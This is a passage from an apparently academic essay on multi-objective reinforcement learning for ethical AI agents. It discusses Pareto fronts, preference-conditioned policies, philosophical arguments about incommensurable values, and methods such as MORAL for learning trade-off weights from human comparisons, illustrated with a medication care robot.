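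On the submarine game, Pareto Q-learning started more slowly than training with weighted sums, but it eventually recovered all ten policies when it explored by choosing at random among undominated actions. It also worked on a version with three objectives. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that the method converges but don't give a formal proof.

The main drawback is the storage required. The agent keeps a set of undominated vectors for every action in every state, and random outcomes increase the number of combinations to consider. If an action may lead to either of two states, each with ten undominated vectors, there are 100 combinations. Hayes and colleagues noted in 2021 that such methods were still limited to problems small enough to store in a table, apart from a first attempt to use neural networks.

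### One network for every trade-off

A third approach trains a single neural network that receives the desired trade-off as an extra input, most commonly as a list of weights on the objectives. These weights vary during training, so the network learns to act under many trade-offs, and experience gathered for one helps with the others. Afterwards, a person can change the network's behaviour by changing the weights, without further training. According to Hayes and colleagues, one comparison found that a single network did better than several separate ones when preferences changed in real time.

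If the weights feed a weighted sum, the network inherits the limits of that rule. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the sum with a rule based on how far each objective falls short of an ideal level $I_k$:

$$u(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\kappa \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k (I_k - V_k)}{\kappa}\right).$$

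When the constant κ is close to 0, the rule picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Kubo et al. prove that, if the agent may randomize, each choice of weights gives exactly one Pareto-optimal value vector, and that a small change in the weights changes this vector only slightly. They also prove that every point on the Pareto front is best for some weights.

For the care robot, changing the weight from 0.66 to 0.67 makes a weighted sum switch from P5 to P1, but now it has little effect. With an ideal level of 1 for both objectives and κ close to 0, the change lowers the share of courses in which the robot follows P5 from about 51% to 50%. A hospital that forbids mixtures of policies cannot benefit from this gradual change. On eight standard test problems, a neural-network version had the best average rank among recent methods on a common measure of front quality, but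 the proofs cover only problems small enough to fit in a table.

Reymond and colleagues give their network a desired outcome instead of weights. Its inputs are the state, the total rewards the person wants by the end of the episode, and the number of steps left. The agent first plays some episodes at random. For each step, it records the state, the total rewards it went on to collect, the number of steps left, and the action it took. The network then learns to predict the action from the other three, as in classification. Next, the agent aims for slightly better totals, and the new episodes become training examples.

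In use, the agent subtracts each reward it receives from the target, as *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) describes for the same method. It therefore needs to keep receiving rewards after training, like other agents that track running totals. The method can reach policies that no weighted sum can select, but it can go wrong when luck affects the totals. Suppose the care robot asks at every dose and, by chance, the patient agrees all ten times. The record then links asking with a score of (1.0, 1.0). A nurse who requests (1.0, 1.0) will get a robot that always asks, and its average score will be (0.5, 1.0).

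### The number of objectives

Every approach needs more computation as objectives are added, and Reymond and colleagues note that the number of optimal policies can grow exponentially. A simple sweep over weights in steps of 0.1 requires 11 training runs for two objectives, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten. In a 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues observe that most work considers only two to four objectives, whereas psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values would require ten, and some agents would need a separate objective for each affected person.

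Faster computing has since eased the limit somewhat. Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, run many simulations at once on graphics processors and approximate a Pareto set within minutes, 26 to 271 times faster than older methods that use ordinary processors. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk with six objectives, including smoothness, efficiency and arm swing. That is still fewer than Schwartz's ten values, and smoothness is far easier to score in a simulator than respect for a patient.

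### Agents that different people can steer

In their overview, Vamplew and colleagues relate these methods to *pluralistic alignment*, the aim of building AI that serves people with different values. Part of that aim is to make the agent *steerable*, so that each user can adjust the trade-off. A coverage set provides this directly, because the agent can switch policies from one user to the next. They describe an agent by Harland and others that picks a policy and watches how a person reacts. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, revises its model of what they want and switches to a policy that fits.

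A set of policies can also serve a group if the rewards cover everything that anyone affected considers relevant and the choice of policy reflects all their interests. Vamplew and colleagues expect that writing one combining rule for the whole group in advance would be very difficult, and such a rule might capture only the average preference and neglect minorities. With a set, the group can consult or vote on the policies in it, though this takes time and has the usual problems of voting. Alternatively, the system can combine each person's own rule, and do so again whenever someone's preferences change. It might multiply people's scores together, so that the scale of anyone's scores doesn't affect the choice.

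Training a separate version of a large language model for every trade-off would take too much computation. Ramé and others, whose work the overview describes, propose a method called "rewarded soups" that needs less. They copy one trained model for each objective and train each copy further on its own reward. When a user asks for a particular trade-off, the system averages the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants. For example, blending 70% of a "helpful" copy with 30% of a "harmless" one produces a new model without further training. Ten objectives therefore take ten training runs, however many trade-offs people ask for. However, averaging parameters is not the same as averaging behaviour, so a blend can do worse than a model trained for that trade-off. An alternative developed by 2024 is closer to the single network described above, because the model's parameters depend on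 the chosen weights. Its developers tested it on three objectives for summarising text. Vamplew and colleagues mention blending as an example of the innovation that many objectives may require, but they give no figures for how close blended models come to specially trained ones. Blending is therefore a promising method but not yet an established replacement for computing the set.

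## Whether a Pareto front avoids weighing moral objectives

A designer can compute a Pareto front without deciding how much of one objective is worth how much of another, so the front seems to let an ethical agent avoid trading its values against each other. Ghasemi and Crowley claim more cautiously that keeping the objectives apart leaves moral trade-offs explicit where a single reward would hide them. They add that moral objectives typically lack a common scale. This matters for a weighted sum, whose choice for the care robot changed from P5 to P1 when the hospital counted compliance in doses, but not for the front, which is the same in any units.

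But the robot has to follow one of the five policies, and whoever chooses it accepts less of one value to get more of another. Ghasemi and Crowley concede that the choice is "fundamentally underdetermined". They also ask whether any design can avoid reducing ethical guidance to a single number, and the answer depends on what counts as reducing it.

### What one choice reveals

P5 has 1.0 more autonomy and 0.5 less compliance than P1. If the hospital values each unit of autonomy at a constant amount of compliance, choosing P5 over P1 implies that this amount is at least 0.5. The committee can make this choice without having a number in mind, and the choice doesn't determine the exact amount, since 0.6 and 60 would both lead to the same decision.

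No weights can select P4, because no constant rate of exchange between autonomy and compliance justifies choosing it. A unit of autonomy would have to be worth at least 0.67 units of compliance for P4 to beat P1, and at most 0.36 for P4 to beat P5. P4 still makes sense for a committee that requires an autonomy score of 0.4 and cares only about compliance after that. This committee also trades one value for the other, but it gives additional autonomy no weight once the score reaches 0.4.

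So an agent can run a policy from the front without having linear weights, even implicit ones. Avoiding a single score is much harder. With its floor of 0.4, the committee ranks the policies P4, P5, P3, P2, P1, and these can be given scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be scored this way, but a ranking of infinitely many may not be. For example, no numerical score reproduces a strict lexicographic ordering of all pairs of real numbers, because each value of the top objective would need its own interval of scores, and the number line cannot contain uncountably many separate intervals.

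The claim that every agent ends up maximising one number is therefore nearly always true of an agent with a complete ranking, but it is not very informative. The scores from 5 to 1 only restate the ranking, so a designer could not have used them to find it. They also don't measure how much compliance a unit of autonomy is worth.

Running P4 shows at most that the committee thought P4 no worse than the other four policies, not that it has a complete ranking. The committee may have no view on how P1 compares with P5, or it may have found P4 and P5 impossible to rank and picked one because it had to deploy the robot that morning. To avoid a single score altogether, a defender of the front has to hold that some policies really can't be ranked against each other, and explain how an agent should act in that case.

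### The cost of refusing a common price

Choosing without a ranking is risky when an agent makes more than one choice. Suppose the robot makes two separate decisions about the same patient. In the first, it gives up 0.4 of compliance to gain 0.2 of autonomy. In the second, it refuses to give up 0.1 of compliance to gain 0.3 of autonomy.

| | First decision | Second decision | Total change (compliance, autonomy) |
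|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Accepts (−0.4, +0.2) | Refuses (−0.1, +0.3) | −0.4, +0.2 |
| Both choices reversed | Refuses (−0.4, +0.2) | Accepts (−0.1, +0.3) | −0.1, +0.3 |

Dominance rules out neither choice, since both options in each decision are undominated. But together, the two choices leave the patient with less compliance and less autonomy than the opposite choices would have. The robot gave up 2 units of compliance for each unit of autonomy in the first decision, then refused to give up a third of a unit for each unit of autonomy in the second. If it had valued a unit of autonomy at any constant amount between a third of a unit and 2 units of compliance, it would have reversed both choices.

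If an algorithm computes one front for both decisions, it discards this combination as dominated. The loss occurs when an agent or a committee chooses from a separate front for each decision. Van Moffaert and Nowé describe an agent that goes wrong in the same way by picking any undominated action at each step.

An agent could protect itself by keeping a record of its trades. Once it has given up 2 units of compliance for a unit of autonomy, it must accept every later trade that gives up less compliance per unit of autonomy. Once it has refused a trade, it must refuse every later one that gives up more. If decisions recur often enough for their gains and losses to offset one another, the agent can avoid this kind of loss only by following this rule. But each decision within the remaining range of exchange rates narrows that range further, so the agent gradually acquires an exchange rate anyway,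 and that rate depends on the order in which cases happened to arrive. Two identical robots that made different choices about their first patient could treat the next thousand differently, and neither could give a reason.

One good defense of letting the trade-off rate vary is that a unit of autonomy may not mean the same thing in both decisions. If the patient was refusing an amputation in the first and a vitamin tablet in the second, 0.2 of autonomy in the first could matter more than 0.3 in the second. But then the autonomy reward is badly scaled, and once the designer corrects it, the argument for a common rate applies again.

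The other answer is stronger and applies when the decisions concern different people. Suppose the first decision is about Ana and the second about Ben. Reversing both choices gives Ana 0.4 more compliance and 0.2 less autonomy, and gives Ben 0.1 less compliance and 0.3 more autonomy. If each patient has their own entry for each value, neither arrangement dominates the other. Someone who denies that Ben's extra autonomy makes up for Ana's loss has no reason to want the same trade-off rate between compliance and autonomy for both patients. The rates might also reflect the patients' own priorities, because Ana may care far more than Ben about deciding for herself. The case for a common rate is therefore strong within one life, but across several lives it depends on whether gains to one person can compensate for losses to another.

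### Options that cannot be ranked

Some philosophers deny that every pair of options can be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Raz calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

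Ruth Chang named this reasoning the *small-improvement argument*. For the care robot, let P5+ be a version of P5 that raises compliance from 0.5 to 0.51. The argument then runs as follows:

1. P5 is neither better nor worse than P1.
2. P5+ is better than P5.
3. P5+ is not better than P1.
4. If P5 and P1 were equally good, anything better than P5 would be better than P1. By 2 and 3 this is false, so they are not equally good.

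No single score fits these judgments. If neither P5 nor P1 scores higher, their scores are equal, and P5+ then scores higher than both.

One can reply that a person who makes these judgments doesn't know enough. In *Hard Choices*, Chang answers with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now, and you are the authority on that. You may find that neither tastes better, and still think so after someone improves the pie by adding whipped cream. Her similar but more serious example is a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

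Pareto dominance matches all three judgments about the care robot, because P5+ dominates P5 and neither P5+ nor P1 dominates the other. But it also leaves some easily compared pairs unranked. A policy that scored 0.99 on compliance and 0.9 on autonomy would not dominate P1, which scores 1.0 and 0, yet hardly anyone would hesitate to choose it over P1. Chang allows for such comparisons between different goods. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, even though the two pleasures are as different as before.

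The small-improvement argument therefore supports a partial ranking that orders more pairs of policies than the Pareto front does. Suppose the committee can't settle on an exact exchange rate between autonomy and compliance but is sure that a unit of autonomy is worth between 0.3 and 0.8 units of compliance. It can then rank any two policies whose order is the same at every rate in that range. P1 ranks above P2 because moving from P1 to P2 gives up 0.83 units of compliance per unit of autonomy gained, which is above the range. P1 and P5 stay unranked because they tie at a rate of 0.5, which is inside it. The Pareto front corresponds to a committee that considers every positive rate acceptable, however extreme, which few people who believe in incommensurable values do.

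Critics of the argument think that the gaps come from vague language. On this view, "better" is like "bald", which has borderline cases that counting hairs wouldn't settle. Either one policy is better than the other or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. The philosopher John Broome holds a version of this view, although it rests partly on a principle about comparatives that others have challenged with many counterexamples. The dispute matters less to a designer than it might seem, because a range of trade-off rates between objectives can represent a vague rate as well as a real gap.

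Raz also argues that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being able to have that kind of relationship. A person offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month is typically indignant. Raz does not rank companionship higher than money, so a person who takes the money does not act against reason, and a lexicographic ordering would misrepresent his view. A hospital could similarly refuse to state what a patient's consent is worth in staff hours, because stating it would change how staff and patients regard each other. This explains why people resist stating an exchange rate, but it doesn't help with the two decisions about one patient, because an unstated rate can be inconsistent too. Chang objects that on Raz's account, whether two things are incommensurable seems to depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

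### Acting without a best option

On Raz's view, an agent facing two incomparable policies has reasons for both, so it may follow either, and a mere want can settle the choice. He considers a pear and a banana incomparable, for example, and says that wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. The care robot could then do whatever the patient feels like. Chang replies that if the desire matters, it should have counted in the original comparison, and if it doesn't, bringing it in changes the question. A patient's wish that decides between two policies therefore belongs in the reward vector as an objective.

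The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other option is better. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), Sen imagines Ashraf, who can stop terrorists either from destroying the historic city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but cannot do both. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may be unable to say that either outcome is at least as good as the other, though he can still say that losing Nineveh is better than losing the whole of Syria. The first two options are then maximal but not optimal, and Sen concludes that Ashraf can reasonably choose either of them but none of the worse ones.

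Sen's standard also rules out doing nothing because of indecision. He recalls Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't work out which of two haystacks was better, though either was better than starving. A care robot that couldn't decide and so offered no doses would score (0, 0), which all five policies dominate. Sen had argued earlier, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

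Sen's maximal options are those left after a person has reasoned as far as possible about the relative importance of their objectives, and he says explicitly that he is not excusing laziness. His argument therefore doesn't justify running any policy on the Pareto front. Every policy there is maximal if dominance is the only ranking, but the front is computed before anyone has reasoned about importance at all. Sen calls a gap in a ranking *tentative* if more information or thought might close it, and most of the gaps on a computed front are of this kind. An agent that follows Sen should use every comparison its designers can defend and treat only the remaining policies as open.

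In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed *picking*, which is selecting an option without a reason for preferring it. Ullmann-Margalit illustrates this with taking one candy from a bowl of identical candies. An agent can pick with a random number generator, and this is the right method for two policies with the same score on every objective. Random picking is harder to justify between P1 and P5. If the robot picked one of them at random for each patient, there would be no reason to give a patient who asked why their every refusal had been overridden.

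Chang accepts picking between equally good options, but not between careers or marriages. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, called being *on a par*. Two options, such as the sorbet and the pie, are on a par if they are comparable and differ in value, but the difference favours neither. She thinks a person facing such options can *commit* by putting their will behind some feature of one option, which creates a new reason to choose it. Otherwise they can *drift*, taking the option that is easiest or that pleases their parents. She considers drifting rational too, since neither option goes against the person's reasons.

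A hospital that adopts P5 because it supports patients making their own decisions has committed to it, while a hospital that keeps the supplier's default setting has drifted. The robot itself probably could not commit, since Chang describes commitment as an activity of a rational agent's will, so the designer or the hospital would have to commit on its behalf.

If someone may choose either of two unranked options, a series of permitted choices can leave them worse off. Suppose the robot follows P1, and its supplier offers an update scoring (0.45, 0.95). Neither policy dominates the other, so the hospital may accept. For the same reason, it may then accept an update scoring (0.95, 0), which leaves it with a strictly worse version of P1. Broome thinks this is not irrational if the hospital has disowned its earlier choice, as it might after a change of management. The problem arises if it endorses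 both choices at once.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that a person can undo a commitment in the next moment, so a commitment doesn't reliably prevent such a cycle. She contrasts commitment with what decision theorists call *resolute choice*, in which a person follows a plan that takes their past choices into account. A program can do this by storing the options it has given up and refusing any option worse than one of them. After the first update, the robot would reject (0.95, 0) because it has already given up (1.0, 0).

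There is also an argument for letting an agent leave some options unranked. In *Difficult Choices* (2007), Ullmann-Margalit argues that if the aim is to maximise some value, no choice is difficult in principle, although it may be difficult to calculate. A robot with fixed weights therefore treats a choice between protecting a patient's life and respecting their refusal as an ordinary calculation. A robot with a range of acceptable weights can detect when those weights favour different options and refer the case to a person. The Pareto front alone would not give it this ability, because almost every choice between options on the front would look difficult.

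### What dominance takes for granted

Which policies are dominated depends on the list of objectives, even though discarding them looks like a step everybody can accept. If the hospital drops autonomy from the list, only P1 remains. If it adds saving staff time, the policy with scores of (0.7, 0.3), which P3 dominates, returns to the front as long as it saves more time than the others. An objective that should not be on the list can also keep a policy on the front. If a company lists its profits as an objective, the most profitable policy is always on the front, whatever it does to patients, because no other policy scores as high on profit (assuming no ties).

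Each entry may also contain trade-offs that somebody has already made, as when the robot earns the same autonomy reward whatever the patient refuses. Chang shows that an option can be no worse than another in any respect and better in one, yet not better overall, if "no worse" includes being on a par. For example, two careers might be on a par in every respect except salary, and the better-paid one need not be better overall. Reward vectors avoid this problem only because numbers are never on a par, so the designer has to force each kind of autonomy into a single order before anyone compares policies.

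Dominance also assumes that more of a good thing is always better. This is false for generosity and, some philosophers think, for pleasure, since too much pleasure may make a life unbalanced. A strict egalitarian would also object to dominance when the entries are scores for two patients, because (0.5, 0.9) dominates (0.5, 0.5) but is less equal.

A further assumption appears when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two results a policy produces:

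| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | (1.0, 0.01) | (0.51, 1.0) | (0.755, 0.505) |
| Policy Y | (0.5, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.75, 0.5) |

X's average dominates Y's, but whichever way the coin lands, neither policy's result dominates the other's. If the results are on a par, it is hard to say what makes X better, since it will not turn out better either way. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who introduced the problem in 2010, thinks one should choose X, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus since. An algorithm that compares expected totals ranks X above Y even if nobody has considered the question.

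Finally, dominance discards fewer and fewer policies as the list of objectives grows. Take two options whose scores are random and independent on each of $d$ objectives. The first beats the second on any one objective with probability ½, so it beats it on all of them with probability $(½)^d$. Either option can be the winner, so the chance that one dominates the other is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d = 2^{\,1-d}.$$

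| Number of objectives | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Average number undominated among 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 5 | 6% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 94 |

Real scores aren't independent. Dominance is more common than in the table when objectives tend to rise and fall together, and rarer when they conflict. The care robot's five policies make ten pairs. If their scores were independent, we would expect dominance in about five of those pairs, but it occurs in none.

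With two objectives, computing the Pareto front can rule out many candidate policies. With the ten values in Schwartz's theory, it might leave 94 policies out of 100, and nearly all the moral judgment would go into choosing one of them. A designer can reduce the number of values by merging related ones, but that requires deciding how much of one value makes up for a loss of the other.

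## Learning the trade-off from people's judgments

People who can't say how much compliance a unit of autonomy is worth can often say which of two courses of treatment went better. An agent can estimate the weights on its objectives from such judgments and then act on the estimate, so no one has to compare finished policies. The designer no longer supplies the weights, but still decides whose judgments to collect and what kind of rule for combining the objectives to fit to them.

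### Rewards from demonstrations, weights from comparisons

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) splits the problem into two stages. The first uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. For each expert, the method trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to tell the expert's recorded actions from the agent's, while the other controls the agent and is rewarded for actions that look like the expert's. The first network thus learns to score actions by how typical they are of the expert, and this score becomes one entry in the reward vector. Each entry therefore represents one expert's behaviour and may mix several values. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the agent's ordinary task.

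The second stage finds the weights:

1. Start with a probability distribution that treats all positive weights, up to a maximum size, as equally likely.
2. Train the agent for a while on the weighted sum, using the average weights.
3. Look through pairs of episodes that the agent has produced, pick the pair for which either answer would rule out many weights, and ask a person which episode is better.
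4. Update the distribution with the answer and return to step 2.

These probabilities describe what the person wants, so they are not credences in moral theories. Updating them requires a model of how people answer. MORAL uses the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, in which a person with weights $\mathbf{w}$ prefers an episode with totals $\mathbf{G}$ to one with totals $\mathbf{G}'$ with probability

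$$\frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}}}{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}} + e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}'}}.$$

Two episodes with equal scores each have an even chance, and the answer becomes more predictable as the gap grows.

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible for the care robot, 0.8 on compliance and 0.2 on autonomy or the reverse, and both are equally likely. A nurse prefers a course of action with totals of 1.0 for compliance and 0 for autonomy to one with totals of 0.5 and 1.0. In the model, this answer has a probability of 55% under the first weights and 33% under the second, so the probability of the first weights rises from 50% to 62%. The average weight on compliance becomes 0.57, and the robot trains with the average weights until the next question.

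If the hospital counted both objectives in doses, from 0 to 10, the same answer would raise the probability to 99.9%, so one careless reply could determine the learned trade-off. Peschl and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing each reward learned from an expert by the total reward that a policy imitating that expert collects.

If every reward comes from demonstrations and the agent gets a bonus for varied behaviour, its behaviour provably has the smallest weighted average difference from the experts' behaviour, as the learned rewards represent it. However, the weights come from a single judge, so that person's preferences settle any conflict between the experts.

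### How MORAL performed

Every expert and judge in the experiments was a program. In the first test, an agent and six lost people share a 6 × 6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner. The hand-written reward counts only the agent's time at the extinguisher. The 50 demonstrations came from an agent trained to save as many people as possible. The answers to 25 questions came from a fixed rule that preferred the episode with more people saved or, in a tie, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

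MORAL saved 5.76 of the six people on average and scored 40.1 on fighting the fire. An older method by Christiano and colleagues, which fits one reward to all the comparisons, saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 on the fire, even with 1,000 questions. That method had no access to the demonstrations or the hand-written reward, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the rewards separate.

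The rule that answered the questions was a strict ranking, yet MORAL matched it closely with linear weights, as a large enough weight allows.

In the second test, the agent has 50 steps on a 16 × 16 grid to deliver parcels, help people and clean tiles without stepping on vases. One expert helps people, the other cleans, and both avoid the vases. The judge has a target ratio, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned. Peschl's group tried every target ratio that gives each task a value of 1, 2 or 3, and most of the resulting policies came close to their targets. The agent broke more vases as the weight on deliveries grew, because the delivery reward does not account for vases.

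The group then removed the delivery reward and used a malicious judge that always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because both experts' rewards discouraged breaking them and no mixture of the two with positive weights could encourage it. This protection disappears if even one reward in the vector is unaffected by the harm, as the delivery reward is.

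Real people also answer inconsistently. When the judge answered one question in ten at random, the policies moved sharply away from the target ratios. Raising the share of random answers further had a smaller additional effect. Even with three random answers in ten, carefully chosen questions worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

### Letting drivers vote

An agent can't learn from demonstrations when people don't do its job themselves. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) gives the example of a traffic light, which drivers cannot demonstrate how to control. In the paper, a simulated light trained to minimise the number of stops kept one road on green permanently while the cars on the other road waited.

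Their alternative trains a separate network for each objective, such as fewer stops or shorter waits. While the light is operating, the simulated drivers approaching the junction vote between the objectives every five seconds. Each network rates the two possible settings of the light. The system rescales each network's ratings to add up to 1, then combines them using weights from the vote. Under majority voting the winning objective gets all the weight, and under proportional voting each objective's weight is its share of the votes.

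Suppose 60% of drivers vote for fewer stops and 40% for shorter waits. The network for stops rates green for the main road at 0.7 and green for the side road at 0.3, while the network for waits rates them at 0.1 and 0.9. Majority voting keeps the main road on green. Proportional voting scores the main road at 0.46 and the side road at 0.54, so the light changes. A minority with more at stake can therefore win some decisions, as long as the networks' ratings reflect those stakes.

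Korecki and colleagues report better overall performance on speeds, stops and waiting times at a simplified simulated junction. But each network learns its ratings as if its own objective will control the light from then on, so the ratings are wrong whenever a different objective wins a later vote.

### Groups that weigh the same values differently

A single judge cannot represent a population that disagrees, and a vote produces only one set of weights at a time. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort people into groups instead. They assume that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means, as they think people do in medicine, but weight the values differently.

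Each person compares pairs of episodes, judging which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The system learns the reward vector from the judgments about values and linear weights for each group of people from the overall preferences. It repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, then adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the answers better. It prioritises getting the meaning of the values right over predicting overall preferences, and it favours groups that differ from one another. At the same time, a single network learns to act under any of the groups' weights, and the system keeps asking people about the new episodes this network produces.

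The group tested this on two simulations that Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors had used. The fire simulation used the values of professionalism and proximity, and had 15 simulated people with five different sets of weights. The car simulation used achievement, safety and comfort, and had 28 people with 14 sets. The table compares the method with two others, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows how much of the range of good trade-offs the groups' policies covered, relative to an agent trained on the true rewards.

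| Simulation | Method | Overall preferences predicted | Judgments about single values predicted | Coverage of good trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Groups, no questions during training | 91.5% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Fire | Questions during training, people grouped afterwards | 92.2% | 89.2% | 77% |
| Fire | Groups and questions together | 96.8% | 95.9% | 96% |
| Car | Groups, no questions during training | 77.1% | 69.5% | 39% |
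| Car | Questions during training, people grouped afterwards | 89.0% | 76.1% | 97% |
| Car | Groups and questions together | 90.8% | 83.9% | 95% |

The learned rewards in the first row predicted more than nine in ten preferences correctly, yet the policies trained on them were useless. Predicting judgments about a fixed set of episodes isn't enough, because training leads the agent to behaviour that those episodes didn't include.

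The combined method usually found four groups in the fire scenario and four to six in the car scenario, so it grouped together some people whose weights differed. In the fire scenario, only 47% of the groups' weights led to policies exactly on the true Pareto front, though the others were usually close.

The method also needs a very large number of answers. In the published settings for the fire, 11 simulated people each compare 300 pairs of episodes in each of 400 rounds. That makes 1.32 million comparisons, each involving three questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need fewer. The simulated people also gave the values the same meanings, so the tests didn't check what happens when people understand the values differently.

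### Inferring weights from behaviour

Watching what someone does takes less of their time than asking them questions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn one person's weights this way, but still use comparisons to learn what the values mean. Good behaviour reveals little about how a person ranks the options they reject. If a firefighter always chooses action *a*, we learn that *a* is better than *b* and *c*, but not whether *b* is better than *c*.

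A person compares two episodes by saying how much better one is than the other, for example by rating both on a scale, because a weighted sum depends on the size of a difference as well as its direction. The system then searches for the weights whose best policy takes each action in each state as often as the person does.

In a larger version of the fire scenario, with 1,200 states and 10,000 comparisons per value, the method recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters almost exactly. The second test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies chose essentially the same routes as the simulated drivers, but the weights were sometimes wrong. For a driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

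Cars also use less fuel on the fast roads in this network, so sustainability and efficiency usually favour the same route, and different weights explain the same choices. The error does no harm in this network. But in a city where the fastest road used the most fuel, the system would give sustainability some weight for a driver who gave it none. The tests also gave the algorithm the drivers' complete policies. With real people, it would have to estimate how often they take each action from a limited number of trips.

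### Where learned trade-offs go wrong

MORAL and both of the 2026 methods fit linear weights, so they can't learn a preference that no such weights express. Suppose a nurse follows the hospital's floor of 0.4 on autonomy. She compares courses of action with the average scores of P1, P4 and P5, and prefers P4 to P5 and P5 to P1. No weights put P4 first, so the Bradley–Terry model has to treat at least one of these answers as a mistake. The weights that best fit her answers make the robot follow P5, and asking her more questions would not change this.

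The model can also treat disagreement as uncertainty. If 60% of answers favour one course over another, it infers a small difference in score. That is correct if everyone is nearly indifferent, but the same split could come from 60 people who are certain the first course is better and 40 who are equally certain the second is. Grouping people can separate these cases, provided the system records who gave each answer and asks each person enough questions. Grouping can still misrepresent a nurse whose answers differ for confused and lucid patients.

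Averaging can then produce a trade-off that nobody holds. Suppose the robot also has a policy that scores 0.9 on compliance and 0.4 on autonomy. Half of the patients put a weight of 0.95 on compliance, which selects P1, and the other half put 0.45 on it, which selects P5. The average weight of 0.7 selects the new policy, which neither half would choose. Both halves rank it second, so it may be a reasonable compromise for a ward that needs a single policy. But if each patient can have a different policy, giving them all the new one is worse for everyone. This can also happen within MORAL, because it trains on the average of its distribution even when the likely weights lie at opposite ends.

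Data without violations provide no information about how to judge violations, as with the distilled rule in Craftax that ranked three killings above one. Missing examples of good behaviour can also cause problems. Peschl's group suspect that the older method never learned to protect vases because its questions rarely included episodes with few broken vases. Choosing questions from the agent's own behaviour makes such gaps likely, since the questions can only cover what the agent already does.

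Finally, the learned rewards can be wrong. Peschl's group found that performance fell when they trained a new agent on rewards they had learned earlier, which suggests that the rewards depended on the situations the original agent had visited. An error in one reward can also look like a preference. The care robot's autonomy reward, for example, gives full weight to refusals by confused patients. A nurse who wants the robot to insist with confused patients will then seem to care little about autonomy, and the robot may start overriding patients who understand what they are refusing. Asking her separately which course better respected autonomy, as the method with groups does, would help show that the error is in the reward, not in her priorities.

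## Handing the choice to people

A nurse who compares courses of treatment gives the care robot evidence about her priorities, but the robot still works out the trade-off and acts on it. A designer can instead have the machine prepare the options and let a person decide. The person can state the rule for combining the objectives before training, pick one of the computed policies after training, or answer the agent's questions or correct what it does during operation.

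One argument for letting people choose the policy is that an engineer who fixes the weights decides how often a robot will override patients the engineer never meets. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, argue that combining ethical objectives in advance puts too much of the burden on engineers, when users, domain experts and philosophers could share the choice. When a hospital picks the policy, patients also know whom to hold responsible, because the hospital can't say the policy came with the software.

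A person can also see what each choice gives up. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a thesis chapter on the same system, gives the example of three actions that score (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two moral values. Each averages 0.5, so an agent that stores only averages has no basis for choosing among them. Anyone who sees the pairs will notice that they must decide whether to favour one value over the other.

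### Stating the rule before training

Stating a rule in advance suits firm commitments, such as a ban on restraining patients. The rule can also vary with the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) describes a planner that uses a different ranking of objectives in each context. A hospital could rank autonomy first for lucid patients and compliance first for confused ones. The planner handles each context separately, then combines the results into one policy without cycles. Otherwise, a robot might leave a ward under one ranking, turn back in the corridor under another, and repeat this indefinitely.

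The method worked in simulation and on a mobile robot. It assumes that someone knows the rankings or can infer them from expert data. The paper acknowledges that such priorities often rest on domain experts' subjective views and have significant ethical implications.

Another weakness of a rule stated in advance is that nobody has yet seen its consequences. A committee can't tell, for example, that raising the care robot's autonomy threshold by 0.01 may cause two in ten doses to be missed.

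### Choosing from computed policies

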